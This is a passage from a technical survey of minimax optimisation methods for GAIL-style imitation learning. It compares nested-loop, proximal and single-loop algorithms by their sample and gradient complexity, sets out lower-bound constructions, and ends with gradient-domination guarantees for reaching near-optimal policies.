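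An inner precision of δ = ε/(2L) keeps the last term below ηε²/8. Each outer step then lowers Φ by at least 3ηε²/8 as long as the gradient norm of Φ exceeds ε. With the largest permitted η, the gradient norm falls to ε within 16κLΔ/(3ε²) outer steps, where Δ is again the initial value of Φ minus its minimum. This bound has the same order in κ as the bound for exact gradients of Φ.

The second factor of κ in the single-loop rate comes back in the inner loop. With κ = 100, a step of plain ascent may close only 1% of the distance to the maximiser, and cutting that distance a thousandfold then takes

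$$\frac{\log 1000}{-\log 0.99}\approx 690$$

steps. Nesterov's accelerated method adds momentum and needs on the order of √κ steps instead of κ for each constant-factor reduction. For an unconstrained inner problem, its standard bound gives

$$\|y_k-y^*\|^2\le(\kappa+1)\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt\kappa}\Big)^k\|y_0-y^*\|^2,$$

which reaches the same precision in 175 steps.

A warm start, which begins each inner loop at the previous y, can save even more steps. The outer step moves x by η‖g‖, which moves the maximiser by at most κη‖g‖ = ‖g‖/(2L). The new inner loop therefore starts within (ε + ‖g‖)/(2L) of its target and has to end within ε/(2L). If ‖g‖ is 2ε, the distance must shrink threefold, which takes 110 plain steps or 65 accelerated ones. Combining a warm start with acceleration saves less than the product of their separate savings, because the factor κ + 1 in the accelerated bound adds about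 44 steps however short the distance is. Early in the run, when ‖g‖ might be 10ε, plain ascent needs 239 steps.

Up to logarithmic factors, these methods need on the order of κ²ε⁻² gradient evaluations in total with plain inner ascent, the same as single-loop updates. Accelerating the inner ascent reduces this to κ^1.5 ε⁻².

### A fixed number of ascent steps

The multi-step method of Nouiehed and colleagues follows this scheme closely. Each stage takes K ascent steps on y, starting from the previous stage's y, and then one projected descent step on x. If the inner player is unconstrained and satisfies the PŁ condition, and the outer variable lies in a bounded set, their theorem guarantees a game-stationary pair after on the order of ε⁻² stages with K of order log(1/ε). K is logarithmic because ascent shrinks the inner error geometrically. The user must choose K in advance, which in principle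 requires knowing κ.

For inner problems that are concave but not strongly concave, their rate is ε⁻³·⁵ up to logarithms. This follows from the count above. The usual penalty of order ε on y makes κ of order 1/ε, so there are about κε⁻² = ε⁻³ outer steps, each with about √κ = ε⁻⁰·⁵ accelerated inner steps. Plain inner ascent, without momentum, would give ε⁻⁴.

One of Nouiehed and colleagues' examples is GAIL for linear quadratic regulators, which are control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters and satisfies a PŁ condition in the policy. To fit their framework, they swap the players and make the policy the inner one, so each stage optimises the policy for a fixed reward and then updates the reward once. The swap is valid for finding a game-stationary pair, which does not depend on the order of play. However, it requires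 solving a reinforcement-learning problem in every iteration, which GAIL was meant to avoid.

### Solving a regression at every step

An earlier example from reinforcement learning does not set an inner precision at all. In Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, the outer variables are a policy π and a value function V, which estimates the discounted future reward from each state. The two should satisfy, for every state and action,

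$$V(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where R is a known kind of feedback, the reward from the environment, and s′ is the next state. This is a Bellman equation with an entropy bonus of weight λ.

The natural objective is the mean square of the difference between the two sides. But that difference contains an average over next states, and an unbiased gradient of a squared average needs two independent samples of s′ from the same state and action. Outside a simulator, an agent can rarely go back for the second sample. Dai and colleagues avoid this with the identity

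$$u^2=\max_\nu\,(2\nu u-\nu^2).$$

The difference u now enters linearly, so one sample is enough. But this linear form requires an inner player ν(s, a), whose best response is u and can be found by least-squares regression.

The main algorithm solves this regression before every update of V and π and takes the outer gradient at the solution. The convergence proof treats the method as stochastic gradient descent on the outer objective and applies a 2013 theorem by Ghadimi and Lan. The squared gradient norm decreases as 1/√N in the number of outer steps N, so reaching a gradient norm of ε takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps.

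That argument assumes the inner problem is solved exactly. Ordinary least squares does this when ν is linear, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network for ν will not reach its optimum. For that case they give a different algorithm with only an asymptotic guarantee.

The regression runs on stored data, which in their analysis all comes from one fixed behaviour policy, so solving the inner problem more precisely requires no further interaction with the environment. GAIL does not have this advantage, because the best reward parameters depend on how often the current policy visits each state, and old samples come from earlier policies.

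### Making each stage convex-concave

A different design solves for both players inside a stage. Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Convex Min-Max Optimization*, introduced a proximally guided method, which adds a quadratic in x around the current centre x̄:

$$\min_x\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}\;\Big\{f(x,y)+L\|x-\bar x\|^2\Big\}.$$

Like the pull towards z in Smoothed-AGDA, this term makes the objective strongly convex in x and leaves it concave in y. The classical convex-concave theory therefore applies within the stage. A saddle point exists, the duality gap can go to zero, and averages of the iterates are meaningful.

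For example, the duality gap of f = xy − x² on [−1, 1]² is at least 1 everywhere. Adding 2(x − x̄)² with x̄ = 0.2 gives xy + x² − 0.8x + 0.08, which has a saddle point at (0, 0.8). One exact stage therefore moves x from 0.2 to the kink of Φ at zero. In general, the stage's solution is the point w in the definition of the Moreau envelope, and moving the centre there is a gradient step on the envelope, so the method can handle kinks in Φ.

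Rafique and colleagues set the inner precision by a schedule in which stage t runs (t + 2)² steps of a stochastic descent-ascent method and returns the average x. For convex-concave problems, the gap at the averaged iterate shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of steps, so it is of order 1/(t + 2) at the end of stage t. Each stage lowers the envelope by an amount proportional to the envelope's squared gradient, up to an error of order 1/(t + 2). Over T stages these errors add up to about log T, so the average squared gradient is of order (Δ + log T)/T. It reaches ε² after about ε⁻² stages, up to logarithmic factors.

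The inner steps add up to about T³/3, which gives ε⁻⁶ in total. With constants of 1, a hundred stages take about 350,000 steps, with 4 in the first stage and 10,201 in the last. The early stages are short because precision would be wasted while the centre is still far from where it will end up.

The stages can be shorter if the objective is yᵀc(x) minus a strongly convex penalty on y, where c is an average over n data points. The stage error then falls like 1/j after j steps instead of 1/√j, so t + 32 steps are enough for stage t, and a hundred stages take 8,150 steps. Each stage must start from the exact maximiser for its centre, which requires one pass through the data. The total computation is of order nε⁻² + ε⁻⁴.

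The penalised GAIL objective has nearly this form, with the feature mismatch m(ω) in place of c(x) and θ in place of y, but it lacks the finite dataset. The learner's half of m is an average over the learner's own behaviour, which a single pass cannot compute exactly. Every inner step also changes the policy, so even the steps within a stage need new samples of that behaviour.

### Proximal-point methods and the ε⁻³ rate

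Later methods, which use exact gradients, kept the quadratic around a centre and solved the stages faster. Lin and colleagues credit Prox-DIAG, by Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), with a rate of ε⁻³, up to logarithms, for merely concave inner problems. Minimax-PPA, by Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), achieves the same rate. Both rates are for value stationarity.

The exponent comes from multiplying the number of stages by the number of steps per stage. These methods need about ε⁻² stages, as before, and each stage must reach a duality gap of order ε². Prox-DIAG uses the strong convexity in x to shrink the gap like 1/k² after k inner steps, so each stage takes about 1/ε steps. Minimax-PPA also penalises y. With the ε² penalty that value stationarity requires, κ is of order ε⁻², and an accelerated solver needs about √κ = 1/ε steps per stage. When f is strongly concave without the penalty, the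 same design takes on the order of √κ ε⁻² gradient evaluations.

Lin and colleagues note that Kong and Monteiro reached ε⁻³ with the work divided differently. Their method takes about ε⁻³ outer iterations, and each subproblem needs only a bounded number of gradients. All these methods are more complicated to implement than alternating updates, and their rates assume exact gradients, which are unavailable in GAIL.

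### The greedy algorithm for GAIL

In GAIL with a linear reward, noise in the inner solution matters less than the bound Lδ suggests. Chen and colleagues prove this for what they call the greedy stochastic gradient algorithm:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta_\omega\,\hat g_\omega\big(\omega_t,\hat\theta(\omega_t)\big),\qquad \mathbb E\,\hat\theta(\omega)=\theta^*(\omega)=\frac{m(\omega)}{\mu}.$$

The estimate θ̂ only has to be unbiased. The policy gradient is linear in θ, apart from an entropy term that does not involve θ, so averaging over the noise in θ̂ gives exactly the gradient at θ\*. By Danskin's theorem, that is the gradient of Φ. Errors in θ̂ therefore add only variance, and the method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on Φ. A simple choice for θ̂ is the learner's average features over a batch, minus the expert's, divided by μ.

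The proof needs a smoothness constant for Φ. Changing ω at fixed reward changes the gradient at a rate of at most L_ω. The maximiser also moves, up to S_ω/μ times as far as ω, and this adds S_ω²/μ. If M_G bounds the expected squared norm of the sampled gradient, each iteration satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\Phi(\omega_{t+1})\le\mathbb E\,\Phi(\omega_t)-\eta_\omega\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\Phi(\omega_t)\|^2+\frac{\eta_\omega^2}{2}\Big(L_\omega+\frac{S_\omega^2}{\mu}\Big)M_G .$$

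Making the last term small enough requires a step size of order ε². Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3, converted to a tolerance on the gradient norm, then gives an iteration count of order

$$\Big(\frac{\ell^2}{\mu}+\lambda B_H\Big)\Big(L_\omega+\frac{S_\omega^2}{\mu}\Big)\frac{M_G}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where the first factor bounds the size of Φ. The result is for value stationarity directly, with no conversion. Unlike the theorem for alternating updates, this one does not need large batches.

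With μ = 0.3, λ = 0 and the other constants equal to 1, the theorem's step size at ε = 0.1 is 0.0023, and its proof gives about 6.9 million iterations. But M_G is probably larger than 1, because computing θ̂ divides the noise in the feature mismatch by μ, which multiplies the noise's variance by 1/μ², or about 11.

### Two ways to lose unbiasedness

Theorem 3 does not bound θ, although the theorem for alternating updates keeps θ in a ball of radius B. Chen and colleagues give no reason for dropping the bound, but projecting the estimate would bias it and break the argument. In the lane example, the learner is outside its lane 20% of the time, the expert 5%, and θ\* is 0.5. An estimate from a single observation of the learner is 3.17 when the car is outside and −0.17 when it is inside, which averages 0.5. Projection onto [−1, 1] would reduce the 3.17 to 1 and the average to 0.07. The policy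 gradient would then average less than a seventh of its correct size.

Dropping the bound still leaves B in the constant L_ω. The maximiser has norm at most 2√2ℓ/μ, and this value can replace B. L_ω then grows like 1/μ, no faster than the term S_ω²/μ beside it.

The second danger is using the same samples to estimate both θ̂ and the policy gradient. When λ = 0, the gradient of Φ is Jᵀm/μ, where J is again the Jacobian of m. This is a product of two averages, so reusing samples biases the estimate, as it does for the squared average in SBEED. If the lane example is treated as a one-step task in which the car is outside with probability σ(ω), the correct gradient is 0.15 × 0.16/0.3 = 0.08. When one observation supplies both estimates, the expected result is 0.51, more than six times the correct value. The assumption that the policy gradient is unbiased for any given θ̂ excludes this reuse,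 so in practice the two estimates need separate batches.

### The cost of an accurate maximiser

A user might still want θ̂ to be accurate, to reduce the variance or because a bound on θ biases the estimate. Better optimisation does not make θ̂ more accurate, since a single step already solves the inner problem when the averages are exact.

The accuracy depends on the number of samples instead. If a feature has variance 1 and the expert's average is known, a batch of M independent samples gives the corresponding coordinate of θ̂ a standard error of 1/(μ√M). For μ = 0.3 and an error of 0.01,

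$$M=\frac{1}{(0.3\times0.01)^2}\approx110{,}000 .$$

Each new policy requires this many samples again. A batch of 8,192, the minimum in Chen and colleagues' experiments, would leave an error of about 0.037 per coordinate. Consecutive steps of a single run are also correlated, so they reduce the error less than independent samples do. If the correlation is multiplied by 0.75 at each step, as in the lane example, reaching the target accuracy takes seven times as many steps, or about 780,000.

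Chen and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about the benefit of accurate inner solutions. They compared one reward step per iteration with ten, which they called greedy, and found similar performance on all three control tasks. But at the reward step size of 0.001 used in the workshop version of their paper, ten steps close only about 0.3% of the distance to the maximiser.

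## Alternating and stage-wise methods compared by cost

Chen and colleagues study alternating updates because, they claim, stage-wise methods are inefficient and practitioners rarely use them. Their theorems give little support to the claim about efficiency, since both of their algorithms need on the order of ε⁻⁴ policy samples. For nonconvex-concave problems in general, stage-wise methods had better guarantees than single-loop methods until September 2026, when single-loop methods matched them. Plain descent-ascent does not reach these rates.

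### The two GAIL theorems in the same units

The alternating algorithm takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations with batches of order ε⁻². The greedy algorithm takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations, but each needs only a fixed number of samples. The iteration counts differ only because the theorem for the alternating algorithm uses large batches.

The greedy algorithm could also use large batches, with ε⁻² samples per iteration for the policy gradient and another ε⁻² for the maximiser estimate θ̂. The error in the gradient of Φ is then of order ε, so each step of fixed size lowers Φ by order ε². On the order of ε⁻² iterations are enough, so the total is again ε⁻⁴ samples. This version does not need an unbiased θ̂, so the algorithm can keep θ̂ inside the ball of radius B. It can also use one batch for both estimates, because the bias from reusing samples shrinks as the batch grows.

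Solving the inner problem accurately wastes samples when the policy step is noisy. If each iteration uses ε⁻² samples to compute θ̂ but only one for the policy gradient, the algorithm still needs ε⁻⁴ iterations, and the total number of samples rises to ε⁻⁶.

The greedy theorem requires far fewer samples once constants are included. With μ = 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 and all other constants equal to 1, the alternating theorem requires about 5 × 10²⁴ policy samples for each unit by which its potential function can fall. The greedy theorem requires about 150 million samples in total. This total counts one sample for θ̂ and one for the policy gradient in each iteration, and assumes M_G = 11 to allow for the noise in θ̂. Most of the difference comes from loose bounds in the potential-function proof, so it can't be used to predict which algorithm would train faster.

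The alternating theorem also guarantees only game stationarity, while the greedy theorem guarantees value stationarity directly. The total number of samples grows like ε⁻⁴, so compensating for the conversion factor of 4.3 calculated earlier takes about 350 times as many samples.

Both algorithms need more computation when the penalty μ is small. In the greedy algorithm, the smoothness constant of Φ is of order 1/μ and the variance of θ̂ is of order 1/μ², so for a given initial gap Δ, the complexity grows like μ⁻³ε⁻⁴. Lin and colleagues' bound for plain descent-ascent, κ³ε⁻⁴, has the same dependence.

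### Total gradient cost by method

The table extends the comparison to general problems. It counts all gradient evaluations and omits L, D, Δ, σ and logarithmic factors. The nested methods are Minimax-PPA for exact gradients and SAPD+ for sampled ones. SAPD+ approximately solves a regularised saddle-point problem in each stage. The new single-loop methods are MC-EGM for exact gradients and SPDE for sampled ones. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) introduced MC-EGM. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPDE and compares it with other methods, and the table takes SAPD+'s rates from that comparison.

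| Method | Stationarity | Strongly concave, exact | Strongly concave, sampled | Concave, exact | Concave, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-timescale updates | value | κ²ε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |
| Smoothed updates | value | κε⁻² | κ²ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | – |
| Smoothed updates | game | κε⁻² | κ²ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ | – |
| Nested loops | value | √κ ε⁻² | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Nested loops | game | – | – | ε⁻²·⁵ | – |
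| MC-EGM and SPDE | value | √κ ε⁻² | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ |
| MC-EGM and SPDE | game | √κ ε⁻² | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻²·⁵ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Lower bound | value | √κ ε⁻² | κε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Lower bound | game | √κ ε⁻² | – | ε⁻²·⁵ | – |

A dash means none of these works states a rate. The strongly concave entries for smoothed updates hold only for small enough ε, and the ε⁻³ entry also requires a small penalty on y.

With ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, plain updates need 10¹² exact gradients to reach value stationarity in the merely concave case, while nested loops and MC-EGM need 10⁶. With sampled gradients, the counts are 10¹⁶ and 10¹². A sharper analysis would not improve the order of the plain method's exact-gradient count, since Li and colleagues' lower bound for it is also of order ε⁻⁶. Ha's lower bound shows the same for the PŁ condition.

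### A chain that every method must follow

Proving a lower bound requires a problem that is slow for every method in some class. Wu and colleagues consider methods that start at zero and change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. Descent-ascent, extragradient and their usual momentum versions are all in this class. The hard problem arranges the coordinates in a chain, so that each gradient lets the method change at most one new coordinate, the next in the chain. The envelope's gradient stays above ε until the method reaches the last outer coordinate, so it needs at least as many gradients as the chain has coordinates.

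In ordinary nonconvex minimisation, such a chain can have about LΔ/ε² links, because keeping the gradient above ε along each link requires the objective to fall by about ε²/L, and it can fall by at most Δ in total.

A minimax problem allows longer links. Wu and colleagues insert a path of N inner coordinates between each outer coordinate and the next. Let a and b be the auxiliary outer variables at the two ends of a path. Maximising over the inner coordinates gives a multiple of

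$$\tfrac12\big(a-\tfrac b2\big)^2 ,$$

whatever N is. The path therefore has no effect on Φ except through this simple term, but the method still has to work its way through N inner coordinates, one gradient at a time.

The size of 𝒴 limits N. The best response along a path has a norm of order Nε/L, and it must fit inside a set of diameter D, so N can be at most of order LD/ε. Multiplying the number of links by the length of each gives

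$$\frac{L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{LD}{\varepsilon}=\frac{L^2D\Delta}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With constants of 1 and ε = 0.01, the chain has 10,000 links with 100 inner coordinates each, and every method in the class needs at least a million gradients to finish.

In the construction by Wu and colleagues, noise slows every step along a path because the sampled gradient usually hides the next inner coordinate. With probability p, the gradient's entry for that coordinate is the true value multiplied by 1/p, and otherwise it is zero, so the average is correct. If the true entry is at most G in size, the variance is at most G²/p, so a variance bound of σ² allows p to be as small as about G²/σ².

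The path spreads the signal over N coordinates, which makes G small, with G² at about ε²/N. Revealing each coordinate then takes about σ²N/ε² attempts, which is of order ε⁻³. There are order ε⁻³ coordinates to reveal, so the total number of attempts is of order ε⁻⁶. Wu and colleagues also have to keep the entries small far from the maximiser, so they let the quadratic terms along the path grow only linearly beyond a threshold.

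### Lower bounds for other methods and measures

The argument so far leaves out methods that try coordinates before a gradient has revealed them. In *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026) extended the ε⁻³ bound to every deterministic method that uses function values and gradients. For each method, they add spare coordinates and rotate the hard problem so that the method's guesses miss the relevant directions. The ε⁻⁶ bound for sampled gradients has no such extension, and Wu and colleagues list arbitrary randomised methods as an open question.

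Pan and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order ε⁻²·⁵ for game stationarity, as did Zhang, Xu and So for a narrower class of methods. Since algorithms attain both this rate and ε⁻³ for value stationarity, game stationarity is easier to reach when gradients are exact. But if the starting x already minimises Φ, value stationarity takes no gradients, while game stationarity still requires a suitable y, which can take on the order of LD/ε gradients to find.

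For strongly concave inner problems with sampled gradients, the best lower bound until 2026 had a factor of only κ^(1/3). Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, raised it to κ, which matches SAPD+ and SPDE. They take a hard minimisation problem H and attach it to the inner variable:

$$f(x,y)=\alpha H(\beta y)-\frac{\nu}{2}\|y-\gamma x\|^2 .$$

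At the best response, the gradient of Φ is γ times the gradient of αH(βy), and γ can be as large as about √κ without violating smoothness. With γ that large, the gradient of Φ falls below ε only when the gradient of αH(βy) falls below about ε/√κ. All the noise is in the αH(βy) term, and the noise variance can still be σ². Each link therefore takes about κσ²/ε² samples, compared with σ²/ε² for ordinary minimisation.

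### How a moving centre replaces the inner loop

MC-EGM, short for moving-centre extragradient with momentum, works on the regularised objective

$$f(x,y)+L\|x-z\|^2-\frac{\mu}{2}\|y\|^2 ,$$

where z is the centre and μ is a small penalty. If f is already strongly concave in y, the method leaves the penalty out. For a fixed centre, this objective has a unique saddle point (x\*(z), y\*(z)). A nested method would approach the saddle point closely before moving z. MC-EGM makes only one extragradient update of x and y, with momentum added for y, and then immediately moves z a fraction β of the way towards x.

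Let p(z) be the value of the regularised objective at its saddle point. This is the Moreau envelope of the penalised value function, and its gradient is 2L(z − x\*(z)). The movement of the centre can therefore be written as

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{\beta}{2L}\nabla p(z_t)+\beta\big(x_{t+1}-x^*(z_t)\big).$$

The first two terms are a gradient step on p, and the last is an error caused by x lagging behind its target. An inner loop would make this error small before z moved. Zhang, Xu and So instead track a potential function that adds p(z) to a measure of the players' distance from the saddle point. Moving z shifts the saddle point, which can increase that distance, but it also lowers p. With a small enough β, the decrease in p outweighs the increase in the distance measure. Chen and colleagues' proof for GAIL balances F against the players' movements in much the same way.

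MC-EGM and smoothed descent-ascent both take on the order of LΔ/(βε²) iterations. In smoothed descent-ascent β has to be of order μ/L, whereas momentum in y allows MC-EGM to use β of order √(μ/L). Value stationarity requires a penalty of order ε², so MC-EGM's β is of order ε and the rate improves from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³. For game stationarity the penalty can be of order ε, and the rate improves from ε⁻³ to ε⁻²·⁵.

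The constants remain large. With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the prescribed β for value stationarity is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the theorem requires about 1.2 billion iterations after a short warm-up. Each iteration takes two new gradient evaluations. For game stationarity, the theorem requires about 230 million iterations.

MC-EGM also returns a different output for each guarantee. For game stationarity, it can bound the residual using gradients it already has, so it returns the best iterate found. For value stationarity, it cannot compute the gradient of the Moreau envelope this way, so it returns a randomly chosen centre, and the guarantee holds on average.

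Nested methods now need less precision in the inner loop. In Pan and colleagues' Tracked-FOAM, each inner loop only has to shrink a measure of the error by a fixed fraction. The solver keeps its momentum and other internal variables when the centre moves, so it loses little progress. This removes the last logarithmic factor from the nested rates. Tracked-FOAM therefore doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' description of stage-wise methods as solving the inner problem to high precision.

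Nested loops could still have an advantage if outer gradients take more computation than inner ones. The lower bounds above assume that each query returns both gradients. Wu and colleagues suggest, based on the structure of their hard problem, that ε⁻² outer gradients might be enough, with ε⁻³ inner gradients in the exact case and ε⁻⁶ in the sampled case. No known algorithm achieves this split, but one that did would matter for GAIL, where policy gradients are harder to estimate than reward gradients.

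### Single-loop methods with sampled gradients

SPDE is a single-loop method that also reaches ε⁻⁶ with sampled gradients. It resembles MC-EGM, with a moving centre, an extragradient update and momentum in y, but it draws three fresh batches per iteration. These batches have to grow as the tolerance shrinks, whereas plain descent-ascent works with single samples. For game stationarity in the merely concave case, SPDE takes on the order of ε⁻²·⁵ iterations and ε⁻⁵ samples, so the batch size is also on the order of ε⁻²·⁵. With constants of 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 iterations with 100,000 samples per batch.

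Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, the penalised GAIL objective is smooth and strongly concave in θ, and its gradient noise has bounded variance, so it satisfies SPDE's conditions. SPDE's complexity bound is then of order κε⁻⁴, which is lower than the bound for plain descent-ascent by a factor of κ². With μ = 0.3 and the smoothness constants L_ω and S_ω equal to 1, κ is about 6, so SPDE's bound would be around 30 times smaller if the other constants were equal.

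Variance reduction offers another way to save samples. A method of this kind evaluates the gradient at the old and new points with the same random sample ξ, then adds the difference to its previous estimate. The difference has little noise if the sampled gradients satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|G(u,\xi)-G(u',\xi)\|^2\le\bar L^2\|u-u'\|^2$$

for all pairs of points u and u′. In ordinary nonconvex minimisation, this lowers the cost from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³.

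For strongly concave inner problems, the gain is similar. A variance-reduced version of SPDE needs on the order of κ^1.5 ε⁻³ samples, and Zhang, Wu and Yang proved that this rate is optimal once ε is below about 1/√κ. With κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the number of samples falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁹, ignoring constants.

Without strong concavity, variance reduction does not improve the exponent for value stationarity. *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* (Song and Xu, 2026) proves that the ε⁻⁶ lower bound still holds for zero-respecting methods, even if they can evaluate any finite number of points with the same sample. For game stationarity, variance reduction lowers the complexity of SPDE from ε⁻⁵ to ε⁻⁴·⁵.

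This technique would be hard to use in GAIL even where it helps, because reusing a sample means exposing two different policies to the same chance events. That is possible in a simulator with a fixed random seed, but not with a robot in the real world.

### One reward step against ten

Chen and colleagues ran the only direct comparison on imitation tasks in these works. They used three simulated control problems: Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum; MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; and the one-legged Hopper. On each task they trained an expert for 500 iterations of PPO and recorded 500 of its trajectories. GAIL then learned from these with either one or ten reward steps per iteration, using a reward that was linear in its trained parameters. The two versions performed similarly on all three tasks, averaged over five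 runs.

The fully trained neural-network reward scored slightly higher but was less stable. Its inner problem is much harder, but Chen and colleagues did not try ten steps with it.

The result leaves open whether solving the inner problem is worthwhile. Even ten of these short reward steps barely move θ towards the maximiser, so neither version came close to solving it in a single iteration. The policy updates were PPO steps, which neither theorem covers. Tuning the step sizes can also hide a difference between the two versions, since ten short reward steps have nearly the same effect as one step ten times as long. Chen and colleagues also plotted performance against iterations, which leaves out the computation used by the extra reward steps.

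The update rule suggests why one short step can be enough. As long as θ stays inside its ball, a reward step gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_\theta\mu)\,\theta_t+\eta_\theta\,\hat m(\omega_t),$$

where m̂ is the feature mismatch estimated from the current batch. Up to a factor of 1/μ, θ is therefore a weighted average of past mismatches, and the weights fade over about 1/(η_θμ) reward steps. With μ = 0.3 and a step size of 0.001, that is about 3,300 iterations with one step each, or 330 with ten. The alternating algorithm thus averages out noise by drawing on thousands of earlier batches, at the price of including data from outdated policies. A stage-wise algorithm that estimates θ̂ from scratch has to collect enough data for every new policy. If the policy changes slowly, the old batches are nearly as informative as new ones and the alternating algorithm saves many samples.

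### How many inner steps practitioners take

Chen and colleagues claim that stage-wise methods are rare but give no survey or citation. Most of the GAIL practice described earlier is consistent with the claim, since it uses at most one discriminator update per policy update.

Wasserstein GANs are the best-known exception to one-for-one alternation. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced them in 2017 and took five steps on the inner network, which they call the critic, for every generator step. They argued for training the critic close to its optimum because a better critic gives the generator a more reliable gradient. In the original GAN, a nearly perfect discriminator can leave the generator with almost no gradient.

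This exception is relevant to imitation learning because GAIL can have the same form. If the set of allowed rewards ℛ consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions, Chen and colleagues' gap between learner and expert is the Wasserstein distance between their occupancy measures. The reward player then has the same task as the critic.

This is still a single-loop method because five steps is a small fixed number, although its designers wanted an accurate inner player. Extra critic steps also take relatively little compute for images, since the generator can produce a new batch in one pass through the network. In GAIL, a new batch for the reward player requires running the agent in its environment again.

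## From a stationary point to an optimal policy

A stationary point of the GAIL objective can be a very poor policy. Several theorems guarantee a nearly optimal policy under further assumptions. Most assume that the learner visits every important state often enough, and those for neural networks also assume far more hidden units than practitioners use.

### A flat region far from the expert

In the one-state task, the expert takes the first action 90% of the time. With the penalty θ²/2 and no entropy term, the best response is θ = σ(ω) − 0.9, so

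$$\Phi(\omega)=\tfrac12\big(\sigma(\omega)-0.9\big)^2,\qquad \Phi'(\omega)=\big(\sigma(\omega)-0.9\big)\,\sigma(\omega)\,\big(1-\sigma(\omega)\big).$$

At ω = −6, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.0025. Φ is 0.403, close to its upper limit, but its slope is only −0.0022, so this policy counts as stationary under a gradient tolerance of 0.01. The slope is small because σ(1 − σ) is close to zero for every nearly deterministic policy, good or bad.

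Gradient descent would eventually leave this region, because the only stationary point of Φ is its minimum. With steps of size 1, it takes about 470 iterations to get from ω = −6 to 0, and about 180,000 from ω = −12.

A learner that exactly minimizes Φ may still not reproduce the expert's behavior. If the only feature in the lane example is whether the car is outside its lane, a learner that is outside 5% of the time has Φ = 0, however fast it drives. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues state their 2020 guarantee for GAIL with neural networks in terms of the ℛ-distance, the expert's largest advantage over the learner under any reward in ℛ. If some reward in ℛ is within 0.05 of the task's real reward everywhere, the learner's average real reward falls short of the expert's by at most the ℛ-distance plus 0.1. If no reward in ℛ is close to the real one, a small ℛ-distance is little evidence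 that the learner performs well.

### Gradient domination

The flat region disappears if the learner adjusts its action probability p directly. Then Φ = ½(p − 0.9)², and the slope at p = 0.0025 is about −0.9. In tasks with several steps, the objective is still not convex in the action probabilities, but a weaker property can replace convexity.

Fix a reward that the learner wants to make high, and let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π, with discount factor γ. Let d_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. For any other policy π′,

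$$V(\pi')-V(\pi)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q(s,a).$$

The slope of V at π in the direction of π′ is nearly the same sum:

$$\langle\nabla V(\pi),\,\pi'-\pi\rangle=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)Q(s,a).$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. The value difference weights each state by how often π′ visits it, and the slope weights it by how often the current policy does. A small gradient therefore implies a small gap to the best policy, unless the current policy rarely visits the states where it could improve most.

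If an episode starts in state s with probability ζ(s), then d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)ζ(s). This limits the ratio of the weights and gives gradient domination:

$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi')-V(\pi)\;\le\;C\,\max_{\pi'}\,\langle\nabla V(\pi),\,\pi'-\pi\rangle,\qquad C=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\zeta(s)}.$$

The coverage constant C is unavoidable in general. In the earlier two-step task, the expected reward is p₁p₂. At the policy (0, 0), both partial derivatives are zero, although (1, 1) has expected reward 1. If a fraction ζ of episodes start in state 2 instead, the slope in p₂ at (0, 0) becomes ζ. The gap to the optimal reward is still 1, so C must be at least 1/ζ.

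### From a fixed reward to GAIL

Agarwal and colleagues proved gradient domination for a fixed reward. In GAIL the reward changes with the policy, but Guan and colleagues show that the property carries over to Φ with the same constant. Let θ̂ be the best response to ω, and let ω\* minimise Φ. Since Φ(ω\*) is a maximum over θ, it is at least F(ω\*, θ̂), and so

$$\Phi(\omega)-\Phi(\omega^*)\;\le\;F(\omega,\hat\theta)-F(\omega^*,\hat\theta)\;\le\;F(\omega,\hat\theta)-\min_{\omega'}F(\omega',\hat\theta).$$

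The right side is the learner's gap under the fixed reward θ̂. Gradient domination bounds this gap by C times the largest slope of F(·, θ̂). By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of F(·, θ̂) at ω equals the gradient of Φ there.

Guan and colleagues use this to analyse two updates of the action probabilities, projected gradient and Frank-Wolfe. Frank-Wolfe moves partway towards the policy that looks best according to the gradient. They also analyse a trust-region update, which multiplies each action probability by an exponential of the action's estimated value, and natural policy gradient for general smooth policies.

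The table gives the number of policy updates and samples needed to bring the average of Φ over the run within δ of the minimum of Φ. It omits logarithmic factors and constants.

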